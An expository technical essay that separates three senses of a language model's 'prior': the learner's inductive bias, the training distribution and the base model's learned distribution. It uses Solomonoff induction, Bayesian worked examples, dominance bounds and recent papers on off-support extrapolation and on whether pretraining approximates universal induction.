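# Inductive bias and training distribution: two different priors in language-model pretraining

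## Three things called "the prior" of a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, during which an optimization procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts a very large body of mostly human writing well. Some people describe the pretrained model as a general-purpose inductor, a system that picks up regularities in nearly any kind of sequence and happens to have been trained on human text. Others describe it as a model of human text and see no particular reason to expect it to be competent at anything else.

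Some of the disagreement between these descriptions is real, but some of it arises because the two sides sometimes use "prior", a term from probability theory, for different things. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims to prove that training approximates the Solomonoff prior, a weighting of computer programs in which human beings play no part. Someone who credits a model with a "human-data prior" means the statistics of what people have written. Someone who works with a finished model may use "the prior" to mean the model's predictions before it is given a prompt.

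### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayesian statistics a learner starts with a list of hypotheses about how its data arise, and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to 1. These starting weights are the prior. (A weight in this sense is a share of belief, and has nothing to do with the weights inside a network.) The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that then arrived. Multiply prior by likelihood for each hypothesis, divide by the total so that the results again add up to 1, and the outcome is the posterior:

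$$w(h \mid x) = \frac{w(h)\,p(x \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} w(h')\,p(x \mid h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $x$ is the data. To predict the next observation, the learner averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability.

This formula does not specify where the prior should come from. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, on which the prior expresses the learner's "inductive assumptions". On this view, the assumptions cannot be justified in any absolute sense, and they have to be restrictive, adequate in some circumstances and not in others. He compares this with a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learning algorithm needs inductive biases, which let it succeed in some possible circumstances and make it fail in others. Because of this parallel, people can speak of a neural network's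 prior even though the network contains no list of hypotheses.

### What pretraining optimizes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the training text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. Training changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

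If the source of a text continues a context with one token 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, a model minimizes its average loss there by giving the two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. That loss is about 0.72 bits. Giving each token 0.5 raises it to 1 bit. Giving the more common token 0.99 raises it to about 1.34 bits, because the loss is very large whenever the other token appears.

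Judged by the loss alone, then, the ideal pretrained model reproduces the probabilities of the source its text came from, which supports the second description. But a context that never occurs in training doesn't affect the average loss, and the model still assigns probabilities there. Even for contexts that do occur, the corpus is a finite sample, and many different functions fit it about equally well. Which of them a network computes depends on the network and how it was trained, which supports the first description.

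### The Solomonoff prior

The ideal behind the phrase "general-purpose inductor" goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a prior meant to suit any sequence that a computer could generate. Its hypotheses are programs, and a program $L$ bits long weighs $2^{-L}$. The prior probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-L(p)}$$

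$U$ is the reference machine, a universal computer, meaning it can run any program. $L(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum leaves out any program that only adds bits to the end of one already in it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from an equivalent definition, the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ when its input is an endless series of fair coin flips. The flips begin with a given program of $L$ bits with probability $2^{-L}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight.

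An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the sequence itself. The Solomonoff prior therefore strongly favors sequences with short descriptions. Universal induction makes predictions by updating this prior on the data seen so far. The probability of a 0 after $x$ is $M(x0)/M(x)$, up to a correction for programs that stop printing.

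One problem with this prior is that program length depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine alters the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, but this number is not guaranteed to be small. Another problem is that nobody can compute the prior exactly. Sterkenburg gives a short argument, which he traces to Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can achieve the goal of universal induction, which is to eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. Given any computable predictor, a computer can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far and appending a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it reliably. Every real network is a computable predictor,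 so each fails on some computable sequences, and calling a network "general-purpose" can only mean that it is very broad.

### The three senses

The learner's prior is the weight that a learning system gives to each possible rule before it sees any data. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the initial weights, and the optimizer, the procedure that changes the weights during training. Nobody writes this prior down, but its effect is that training arrives at some functions far more often than at others that fit the same data. The looser term "inductive bias" often suits it better. In the dialogue *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a participant named Lucius suggests how such a preference might arise. On a universal machine, simpler hypotheses correspond to exponentially more programs of a given length, so even a uniform prior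 over those programs favours simplicity. If a network behaves somewhat like a universal machine, with settings of its weights in the role of programs, it may inherit the same preference. Lucius hedges this with "maybe, sorta, kind of", and the step from machine to network is the part that needs evidence.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. In pretraining, these are mostly human text that a laboratory has collected and filtered. The distribution does not depend on the network trained on it. People call it a prior because it largely determines what the trained model expects by default, but strictly speaking it is not one, since its samples enter Bayes's formula as data. Its support is the set of contexts to which it gives more than negligible probability, and all other contexts are off-support.

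A base model is a network at the end of pretraining, before any further training. Its prior is the distribution it has learned, treated as the starting point for a prompt or for more training. The probability the model gives to a continuation after a prompt equals the probability it gives to the prompt and continuation together, divided by the probability it gives to the prompt alone. A Bayesian learner conditions on data in the same way, so "prior" is an apt name. The distribution is a prior relative to the prompt, though it is something like a posterior relative to the pretraining corpus.

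One language model therefore involves two learners, and a claim about its "induction" can be about either. One is the training procedure, which changes the network's weights. The other is the trained network, which can adapt to a pattern in its prompt without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. Cole Wyeth's 2025 forum post *LLM In-Context Learning as Approximating Solomonoff* describes pretraining as a fairly simple algorithm, and in-context learning as a very complicated one that uses a massive number of learned parameters and needs fewer examples. Pretraining starts from the learner's prior, while in-context learning starts from the base model's prior, which already includes whatever the network learned from the pretraining text.

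### A worked example

A small example separates these quantities. A learner sees the sequence 010101 and has to predict what follows, considering only three rules. Rule A starts with 0 and alternates forever. Rule B does the same for six symbols, then repeats the sixth forever. Rule C picks each symbol by a fair coin flip. Learner 1 begins with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on A, B and C. Learner 2 begins with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

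The likelihood of 010101 is 1 under rule A and under rule B. Under the coin it is 1/64, as for any six-symbol string. For learner 1, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and about 0.0047 for the coin. Dividing each product by their total, about 0.7047, gives the posterior. For learner 2, the values for A and B are swapped and the total is the same.

| Rule | Likelihood of 010101 | Learner 1 before | Learner 1 after | Learner 2 before | Learner 2 after |
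|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, alternates for ever | 1 | 0.6 | 0.851 | 0.1 | 0.142 |
| B, alternates six times, then repeats | 1 | 0.1 | 0.142 | 0.6 | 0.851 |
| C, fair coin | 1/64 | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.007 |

The next symbol is certain to be 0 under A, cannot be 0 under B, and is 0 with probability one half under C. Learner 1 therefore gives 0 a probability of 0.851 plus half of 0.007, or about 0.855. Learner 2 gives it about 0.145, so the two learners make opposite predictions from the same data.

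The data did teach them something. For learner 1 the odds of A against the coin rose from 2 to 1 to 128 to 1, and both learners have all but dismissed the coin. What six symbols could not do was change the odds between A and B, because those two rules had made identical predictions up to that point. Learner 1 still favours A by 6 to 1, and learner 2 still favours B by 6 to 1, exactly as they did at the start. (The same holds for any Bayesian learner and any two rules that gave the data the same probability.)

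One more symbol can settle this disagreement. If the seventh symbol is a 0, rule B is ruled out, and learner 1 gives a probability of 0.998 to a 1 in the eighth place, while learner 2 gives it 0.989. But a rule that alternates for seven symbols and then repeats the last one would still fit, and a learner that gave most of its weight to that rule would still disagree with the others. There is a rule of this kind for every length.

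If learner 1 starts with the same initial preferences but sees 001100 instead, rules A and B have zero likelihood because both require a 1 in the second place. Only the coin remains, so learner 1 gives the next 0 a probability of one half. Its initial preference for A, which almost entirely determined its prediction in the first case, now has no effect. Learner 2 also gives one half, so changing the learner, which reversed the prediction for 010101, makes no difference for 001100.

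The learner's prior still matters in the second case because of the rules it leaves out. Many people would see a pattern in 001100, with each symbol written twice, and would expect a 1 next. Neither learner can predict this from the pattern, because neither has that rule on its list, and no amount of data gives weight to a rule that started with none. If learner 1 had moved only 0.01 of its starting weight from the coin to a rule for doubled symbols, that rule would hold about 0.69 of the posterior after 001100, and the learner would give a next 1 a probability of about 0.84.

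Three different numbers could be called learner 1's "prior" for rule A. Before any data, the learner gives the rule a probability of 0.6. After it has processed 010101, the probability is 0.851, which is the relevant starting point for someone who first meets the learner then and wants to predict how it will treat the next few symbols. If the source that emitted 010101 produces alternating sequences only one time in ten, 0.1 could also be called the prior, although this number appears nowhere in the learner's calculations. In this small example, the three numbers correspond to the learner's prior, the base model's prior and the training distribution. A real network has no table of rules from which to read off the equivalent of 0.6, and a statement such as "the model has a strong prior for simple patterns" leaves open which of the three is meant. Arguments about AI alignment have gone wrong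 because of this ambiguity.

### "For internetdata"

In a forum argument over what language models can and cannot become, one commenter combined two of these ingredients by saying that current models approximate "something like a speed prior solomonoff inductor for internetdata". A speed prior is related to the Solomonoff prior but penalizes programs for being slow as well as long. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) lists it among the approximations that researchers developed because exact Solomonoff induction is out of reach. In the commenter's phrase, "speed prior solomonoff inductor" describes the learner, and "for internetdata" names the training distribution. Lucius's description of deep learning as a crude approximation of Solomonoff induction run "on that data" also combines a claim about the learner with a reference to its data.

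The commenter introduced the phrase as a "glib formality", and it is not evidence that networks favour short and fast programs. It is useful because it does not make anyone choose which prior they mean. In the same comment, the commenter says that whole domains stay out of practical reach for a system that only predicts human data. The example given is learning to beat AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, using only human games played before 2014. Someone can hold that view and still think well of the learner, because the objection is to its training data.

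The Solomonoff prior depends on the reference machine, so one could try to merge the two parts by picking a machine on which ordinary human text has very short programs. Wyeth considers this in *LLM In-Context Learning as Approximating Solomonoff*, arguing that in-context learning suits the distribution of internet text, while Solomonoff induction suits the universal distribution. Given the right machine, the distribution of internet text may be a special case of the universal one, but Wyeth finds that "a bit of a stretch". The reservation seems right, because a machine on which English essays and forum threads have short programs would need a good part of the statistics of English built into it, and the only place to get those statistics is the text. The mathematics permits such a machine, but the learner's prior would then contain what the training distribution was supposed to supply, and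 we could no longer ask how much each contributes to a model's predictions.

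## What theory says about a learner's prior after it has seen the data

In the 010101 example, two learners with different priors still disagreed after six symbols because those symbols fitted the rule each one favoured. More data would have removed some of their disagreements and left others unchanged. For universal induction, a short calculation shows how much the starting weights can still worsen a learner's predictions on data from a given source.

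### The dominance bound

A source is a rule that gives, for each finite sequence $x$, the probability $\mu(x)$ that the source's output begins with $x$. A source is computable if some program can calculate these probabilities, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program. A fair coin is a computable source with a very short program.

The Solomonoff prior is a sum over programs, but the programs can be sorted by source. A universal machine can read a program in two parts, first a description of a source and then the random bits that this source turns into output. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses this to prove that the sum over programs equals a weighted average over sources:

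$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the probability that a series of fair coin flips begins with a description of $\nu$. The flips match one particular description of $K(\nu)$ bits with probability $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so the weight is at least that large. (This assumes that $K$ counts descriptions in the form this machine reads. Another convention adds a fixed number of bits.)

No term in the sum is negative, so dropping all of them except the one for $\mu$ can only make the total smaller:

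$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property is called dominance, and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes it as the central ingredient in the proof that universal predictions converge to the true ones. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$$

Both logarithms are total losses, because a sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the losses on the symbols add up to minus the logarithm of the sequence's probability. The universal predictor therefore loses at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than $\mu$ does on any sequence of any length.

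The argument works for other mixtures too. Sterkenburg proves that, on every finite sequence, a Bayesian mixture's loss exceeds that of any predictor in its pool by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. Learner 1 in the earlier example gave the alternating rule a weight of 0.6, so its total loss can exceed that rule's by at most 0.74 bits.

The learner's prior enters the bound only through this one number. If one learner gives a source a starting weight of $2^{-100}$ and another gives it $2^{-1000}$, the second learner's guarantee is looser by 900 bits in total, however much data it sees. For this reason, Sterkenburg argues that universal prediction is reliable because of dominance, and that it is unclear what a preference for short programs adds. That seems right for long runs of data from the source, but much less so for questions that the data never settle.

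### Human text as the source

Suppose that human text, considered as a source, had a complete description one gigabyte long. Nobody knows the real figure. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so $K(\mu)$ would be $8 \times 10^9$. Now give a universal inductor $10^{14}$ bits of text, or 12.5 terabytes. Its average extra loss is at most

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{10^{14}} = 0.00008 \text{ bits per bit of text.}$$

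In this calculation, $\mu$ can be any computable predictor and need not be the true source of human text. It could be a language model whose code and weights fit into a gigabyte. On every text ever written, the universal inductor's total loss would be at most 8 billion bits more than that model's. This bound requires no assumption about where text comes from. But to conclude that the inductor's predictions approach the true probabilities, we have to assume that text is a sample from some computable source. Sterkenburg counts this as an inductive assumption in its own right, and one that is hard to evaluate.

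If we grant it, most individual predictions must also be close to the true probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives Solomonoff's result that the squared differences between the universal predictions and the true probabilities have an expected sum below $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant, even over an endless sequence. With the assumed gigabyte, this is about 5.5 billion. Each difference of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of bits with a difference that large is at most about 550 billion. That is one in 180 of the $10^{14}$ bits, and the proportion falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

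*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) derives a similar bound for decisions. If a predictor that knew the true source guessed 10% of these bits wrong, the bound implies that the universal predictor would guess at most about 10.7% wrong on average. These results don't require passages of text to be independent of each other.

Once a universal inductor has processed enough human text, its predictions for such text therefore match the human-text distribution. Testing it on more ordinary text would not distinguish "universal induction over human text" from "a human-data prior," because both describe the same predictions.

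The average still allows large local errors. Eight billion is one part in 12,500 of $10^{14}$. If some obscure notation made up that share of the corpus, the inductor could lose an extra bit on every bit of it and still satisfy the bound.

### Questions that the data never settle

Bayes's formula gives a simple rule for the odds between two hypotheses $a$ and $b$ after data $x$:

$$\frac{w(a \mid x)}{w(b \mid x)} = \frac{w(a)}{w(b)} \cdot \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

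In the 010101 example, the odds between rules A and B did not change because the last factor was 1. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything the source will ever produce, their odds will never change.

Suppose one hypothesis is the human-text distribution, and a second is identical except that it predicts an endless run of the letter z after one long string of symbols that nobody ever writes. No corpus of human text can distinguish the two. If the second needs a program 20 bits longer, a universal inductor initially gives the first $2^{20}$ times as much weight, or about a million times as much. After $10^{14}$ bits of human text, the ratio is still about a million to one. If the inductor is then given the strange string, its prediction depends on the weights it assigned before seeing any data.

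The dominance bound doesn't constrain the prediction here, because the human-text source gives the strange string a probability of zero and the inequality reduces to $M(x) \ge 0$, which is true of any predictor. The prediction now depends on the preference for short programs, which hardly mattered on ordinary text. It also depends on the choice of reference machine, because on some machines the program that ends in z is the shorter one. Sterkenburg cites a proof that for each pair of universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge. Such sequences are exceptional in that every computable source produces them with probability zero, but an off-support prompt is exceptional in the same way.

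A universal inductor that has seen only human text can still learn to predict something else if it keeps updating. Suppose that after $10^{14}$ bits of text the input turns into alternating 0s and 1s. The inductor's mixture includes the hypothesis "human text up to this point, then alternation". Suppose this hypothesis takes 60 more bits to describe than "human text throughout", mostly to specify the position of the switch. Its odds against "human text throughout" start at $2^{-60}$ and are still $2^{-60}$ at the switch, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. If "human text throughout" gives each new bit a probability of one half, the odds then double with every bit, reaching 1 to 1 after 60 bits and 1,024 to 1 after 70.

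Ordinary universal induction takes in one sequence, so training text and prompt have to be joined end to end. A pretrained network's weights, however, normally stop changing before it receives a user's prompt. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry et al., 2024) adapts the Solomonoff prior to fit this case. In this version, the learner uses a set of training sequences to update the weight it gives each hypothesis, then applies the hypotheses to the prompt without updating those weights again.

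Mészáros and colleagues also change what counts as a hypothesis. A probability distribution over whole sequences does not specify what follows a prompt of probability zero, because calculating that would mean dividing zero by zero. They therefore define each hypothesis as a list of next-symbol predictions, one for every possible context, including contexts of probability zero. Many such lists match the training distribution perfectly and differ only in their predictions for those contexts. Even with unlimited training data, these predictions still depend on the prior weights. Mészáros and colleagues propose weights of $2^{-K}$ so that the simplest list consistent with the data counts most.

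Some of these lists describe predictors that adapt to a new pattern within a prompt, and others describe predictors that do not. If the weights over hypotheses are frozen, any recovery like the one after 60 bits has to come from such adaptation. On prompts far from anything in the training data, the learner's prior, rather than the data, may therefore determine whether it happens.

### What the training loss determines

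Whether neural network training comes close to universal induction is a separate question. Pretraining lowers a cross-entropy loss, and we can ask directly what that loss determines.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start from the raw distribution of available data, $P$. Developers filter some of it out and repeat other parts, which amounts to multiplying the probability of each example $x$ by some factor and rescaling so that the total is again 1. They call the result $P_w$. It is the training distribution. A model $Q$ trained on it has the expected loss

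$$\mathcal{L}_w(Q) = H(P_w) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_w \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the curated data, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using $Q$'s probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The earlier source that splits 80 to 20 between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, which no training can reduce. The model that gave each token 0.5 has a divergence of 0.28 bits, and the one that gave the common token 0.99 has a divergence of 0.62.

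With no restriction on the model, the optimum is $Q = P_w$, the curated distribution itself. Suppose the raw data contain equal amounts of two kinds of text, and a filter keeps all of one kind but only a quarter of the other. The curated data are then 80% the first kind and 20% the second, and the optimal model reproduces those proportions. The loss contains no information about the original proportions or about whether the filter was a mistake.

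Real models fall short of this optimum for two separate reasons. An architecture can represent only some distributions, so the best available model is the one in its class with the smallest divergence from $P_w$. Training also stops short of that best model, leaving an optimization error. Zenil and colleagues note that if extra computing power only reduces this error, it brings the model closer to the same target. Using that power for a larger network changes the class of available models, which they count as a change of architecture. Curation is part of the training distribution, while the model class and the optimizer's behaviour are part of the learner.

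Zenil and colleagues use the decomposition to argue against describing language models as Solomonoff inductors. The decomposition is a standard identity, which people who favor that description can also accept. It implies that a low loss is evidence of a good match to the training distribution, but not that the match is useful for every purpose.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) gives an example in which matching the training distribution seems to do harm. The study compares the token frequencies in a training set with a reference distribution that treats all entities alike. A model that reproduces the training frequencies, including accidental patterns, has the lowest possible loss, lower than that of the reference. Yet in every run, a model trained to predict every next token was less accurate on questions outside the training distribution than one trained only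 on the answers.

### Equal loss and different behaviour

Contexts that never occur in training do not affect the divergence. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Position* that a low test loss cannot explain some of the most interesting abilities of language models. A model's behavior after a zero-probability prompt is non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it.

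They illustrate this with a toy language in which every sequence is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as aabb. The language has two rules. A sequence must have as many a's as b's, and no a can come after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the rule about order, so it never occurs in training. A model could still satisfy the rule about numbers by adding bb, but its training loss would be the same whatever it added.

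Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, on this language. They then gave it eight-symbol prompts that broke the rule about order. Averaged over 20 runs, it completed 43.7% of them with equal numbers of a's and b's, compared with 0% for untrained networks. They also trained two models with an extra training signal, one with examples that encouraged equal numbers on such prompts and one with examples that discouraged them. All three kinds of model reached the same test loss, but they completed the rule-breaking prompts very differently.

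This establishes that the test loss cannot distinguish these models. It is weaker evidence about how much ordinary training leaves undetermined, because the two additional models received information about off-support prompts that the first did not. Mészáros and colleagues address that question more directly by training several architectures on the same toy language without such information. Transformers kept the numbers equal on 66% of off-support prompts, compared with 38% for the LSTM, an older recurrent design, and 30% for Mamba, a newer one. Their test losses were 0.022, 0.019 and 0.019 respectively, so the transformer extrapolated the rule more often despite a slightly worse loss.

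These percentages are rough because each is an average of five runs that varied a good deal. Mészáros and colleagues also reported the highest accuracy reached, which may partly explain why their transformer scored so much better than the earlier one. Even so, the training distribution can't explain the differences between architectures, because it was the same for all of them.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove a related result for prompts that are very rare but possible, since zero-probability prompts might seem too artificial to matter. They use a theoretical model of pretraining in which each document has a hidden topic and a perfect predictor is known to learn a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt that strings together many examples is an improbable document, and it becomes less probable as it gets longer.

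Their proof constructs a second predictor that is identical to the first except after such prompts, where it swaps the probabilities of the most likely answer and the runner-up and so fails at the task. Because the prompts are so rare, the divergence between the two predictors can be arbitrarily small. A model can therefore match the pretraining distribution almost perfectly and still lack in-context learning.

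The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that training would ever find it. The altered predictor follows the original everywhere except on one narrow class of prompts, and a learner with any preference for simple rules would presumably avoid it. Reizinger and colleagues make much the same point when they say that training reaches some of the equally good models more often than others, so that inductive biases are "akin to a prior distribution over models". (Human text also contains plenty of lists of worked examples, so real prompts of this kind may be less rare than those in the theorem.)

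Two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its predictions. Training the larger network favoured a different solution with the same pretraining loss, and after fine-tuning, the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy on later tasks. The distribution a base model has learned therefore doesn't fully determine what it will become after further training.

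A model's internal workings are also hard to infer from its predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under certain conditions, two models in this class with exactly the same output probabilities must have internal representations that are linear transformations of each other. But the paper also constructs pairs whose outputs are nearly the same, as measured by KL divergence, and whose representations are not linearly related.

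### Which prior governs a prediction

In contexts that are common in human text, any learner whose prior gave the training distribution some positive weight ends up predicting close to that distribution. The prior then adds only a limited amount of total loss, most of which the learner has already incurred. The prior still determines predictions in contexts that the training distribution never produces, however much text there is, because more text of the same kind never tests the competing predictions.

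With finite data, both matter even for ordinary text. If the description is one gigabyte, the dominance bound allows an extra loss of one bit per bit of text after 8 billion bits. A predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability does no worse than this, so the bound guarantees nothing useful at that point. After 800 billion bits, it allows an extra loss of 0.01 bits per bit. Until the data outweigh the starting weights, a learner whose prior suits human text can predict it far better than one whose prior does not.

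If the hypotheses have continuous parameters, the extra loss also keeps growing. For smooth families of sources with $d$ such parameters, Hutter gives a bound in which the extra loss rises by about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits after $n$ observations. For $10^{14}$ observations, that is roughly 22 bits per parameter, plus a term that depends on the prior and does not grow. His examples are families such as Markov processes, and it isn't obvious that the formula carries over to large neural networks.

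The decomposition above concerns the distribution the text comes from, but training minimizes the loss on a finite sample. Most long contexts in the sample occur only once, and a model gets the lowest training loss on them by giving a probability of 1 to the token that followed. A lookup table could do this, but it could not predict the next token in a sentence it had not stored. Networks do much better than lookup tables on new sentences. The training loss alone cannot explain this, so the learner's prior must be part of the explanation.

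The base model's prior is something like a posterior relative to the corpus, and it reflects both the corpus and the learner's inductive bias. The corpus mainly determines what the model expects from common kinds of text, while the learner's bias mainly determines how it responds to a string that nobody writes.

Most real prompts fall somewhere between these extremes. An email someone wrote this morning resembles text in the corpus but isn't in it, so the corpus frequencies don't directly give the next word. The network has to treat the email as similar to some training contexts and different from others. A large corpus settles many of these comparisons, because poor ones raise the loss on other emails. Where the corpus has too few related examples to penalize a poor comparison, the learner's own bias determines which contexts it treats as similar.

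## The claim that training on text is Solomonoff induction

When a corpus is consistent with more than one prediction, the learner's bias determines which one it makes. If that bias were close to the Solomonoff prior, "universal induction over human text" would be a literal description of pretraining. Two papers argue for something like this, one as a hypothesis and the other as a result it claims to prove.

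### A hypothesis about transformers

Young and Witbrock (2024) propose this hypothesis in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*. They suggest that transformers approximate universal induction more closely than any other existing method of sequence prediction. They apply this to both learners in a language model: the trained transformer when it responds to a prompt, and stochastic gradient descent (the usual kind of optimizer) during training. A universal inductor has no separate training phase, so they treat the whole training corpus as part of what the inductor has already read.

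Part of Young and Witbrock's evidence is that neural networks can imitate any computer program. Siegelmann and Sontag showed this in 1992 for recurrent networks, and later papers showed it for transformers. Young and Witbrock suggest that a network could therefore hold a Bayesian mixture of programs. One would build a network to imitate each program, then average the networks' weights, counting the more probable programs more heavily.

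They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialized network contains smaller subnetworks that would do about as well as the whole if trained alone. They infer that a large random network contains something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the useful ones, much as Bayesian updating does.

Neither argument gives the claim much support. A prior consists of the weight given to each program, and we can't infer those weights from a network's ability to represent every program. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't generally produce a network that averages their predictions. Young and Witbrock themselves point out that the imitated programs would all have to keep track of their progress in the same neurons. Lottery-ticket research has found good subnetworks for particular tasks, which is much weaker than finding one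 for every program.

Young and Witbrock list evidence against their hypothesis too. Delétang and colleagues found that transformers generalize well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, but do worse as the tasks require more powerful kinds of computation. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers on the output of random programs, and these often became the worst of the models tested when sequences were longer than those in training. (Young and Witbrock think the way these transformers represented positions may be to blame.)

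In response, they propose the weaker hypotheses that a transformer might be a universal inductor with limited memory, or a mixture of simpler machines such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. This seems more plausible, but a mixture of finite-state automata is not a universal inductor. Its pool leaves out many computable sources, and the dominance bound doesn't guarantee that it predicts those well.

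### From a trained model to a family of programs

Wan and Mei take a trained language model and any text $x$, and construct programs that print $x$ and continue it. They show that the total weight of these programs depends on the model's loss.

The construction relies on arithmetic coding, which turns a predictor into a compressor. It gives probable tokens shorter codes than improbable ones, so the code for a whole text is about as long as the model's total loss on it in bits. Wan and Mei call this code $e(x)$. To decode the text, a computer runs the same model again to get the same probabilities at each step.

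A program also includes the number of decoding steps, $n(x)$, so that it stops decoding at the right point. After recovering $x$, it samples a continuation from the model, with a random seed $s$ that determines the tokens. Different seeds give different programs whose outputs all begin with $x$, and the Solomonoff prior counts all of them.

With $m$ standing for the model's weights and the code that runs it, a complete program has four parts:

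$$f(x,s) = (m,\; n(x),\; s,\; e(x))$$

The model stays the same after training, so Wan and Mei build $m$ into the reference machine and drop it from the program. They write the remaining three parts in Elias gamma code, which lets the machine recognize where each part ends and takes about $2\log_2 N$ bits for a number $N$. If $\ell(x,s)$ is the length of the resulting program, the total weight of the family is

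$$\overline{M}(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{\infty} 2^{-\ell(x,s)}$$

All these programs also count towards the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ on this machine, so $\overline{M}(x) \le M(x)$. Lowering the model's loss on $x$ shortens $e(x)$ and raises $\overline{M}(x)$. This is the basis of Wan and Mei's claim that training approximates the Solomonoff prior.

Suppose $x$ has 1,000 tokens and the model loses 3 bits on each. The arithmetic code is then about 3,000 bits long, marking where it ends takes about 23 more, and writing the number 1,000 takes 19. The seeds don't change the total, because their weights add up to 1 (1/2 for seed 1, 1/4 for the next two together, 1/8 for the next four together, and so on). The family therefore weighs about $2^{-3042}$. If further training reduces the loss to 2.5 bits per token, the family's weight rises to about $2^{-2542}$, an increase by a factor of $2^{500}$.

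The claim about prediction follows from comparing weights before and after another token. Adding token $a$ to the text lengthens the arithmetic code by about $-\log_2 P(a \mid x)$ bits, where $P$ is the model's probability, so the family's weight shrinks roughly in proportion to $P(a \mid x)$. For a text of $t$ tokens, Wan and Mei obtain

$$\overline{M}(a \mid x) \approx \frac{t^2}{4(t+1)^2}\,P(a \mid x)$$

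The fraction is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The 4 comes from allowing two extra bits of code per token, which is more than arithmetic coding normally needs. Wan and Mei conclude that the model's next-token probabilities approximate Solomonoff induction.

Wan and Mei also use the theory to predict that a model should adapt fastest to examples it currently predicts badly, because its probabilities there are furthest from the right ones. To test this, they gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters labelled examples in the prompt, followed by texts to classify. They compared examples whose correct label the model considered least likely with examples whose correct label it considered most likely. The unlikely examples led to higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points.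 But they did not compare either set with randomly chosen examples. Many theories of learning would also predict that models learn more from hard examples than from easy ones, so the result is weak evidence for this theory in particular.

### What the lower bound leaves open

After rescaling, the family's prediction for the next token is the model's own prediction. The derivation doesn't require the model to predict well. If we replace the language model with a fair coin, the arithmetic code takes one bit for each bit of $x$, and the family again has a small but positive weight. The family then predicts the next bit with probability one half, as the coin does, so by the same reasoning the coin would approximate Solomonoff induction. The conclusion has content only if $\overline{M}$ is close to $M$, which Wan and Mei's 2025 derivation assumes by putting an approximation sign between the two.

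Zenil and colleagues accept that $\overline{M}$ is a valid lower bound and that training can raise it. Their main objection to the proof is that a rising lower bound need not converge to the quantity it bounds, because programs outside the family may still hold most of the weight.

Suppose a 500-bit program prints an endless stream of bits that looks random. The Solomonoff prior gives the first 10,000 bits of the stream a probability of at least $2^{-500}$. A language model that finds no pattern gives each bit a probability of one half, so $\overline{M}$ is below $2^{-10000}$. Training the model on more text might greatly raise $\overline{M}$ for essays and emails without raising it for this stream. A universal inductor's total log loss on the whole stream is at most 500 bits, so nearly all of its later predictions must be almost certain and correct, while the model still gives each bit a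 probability of one half.

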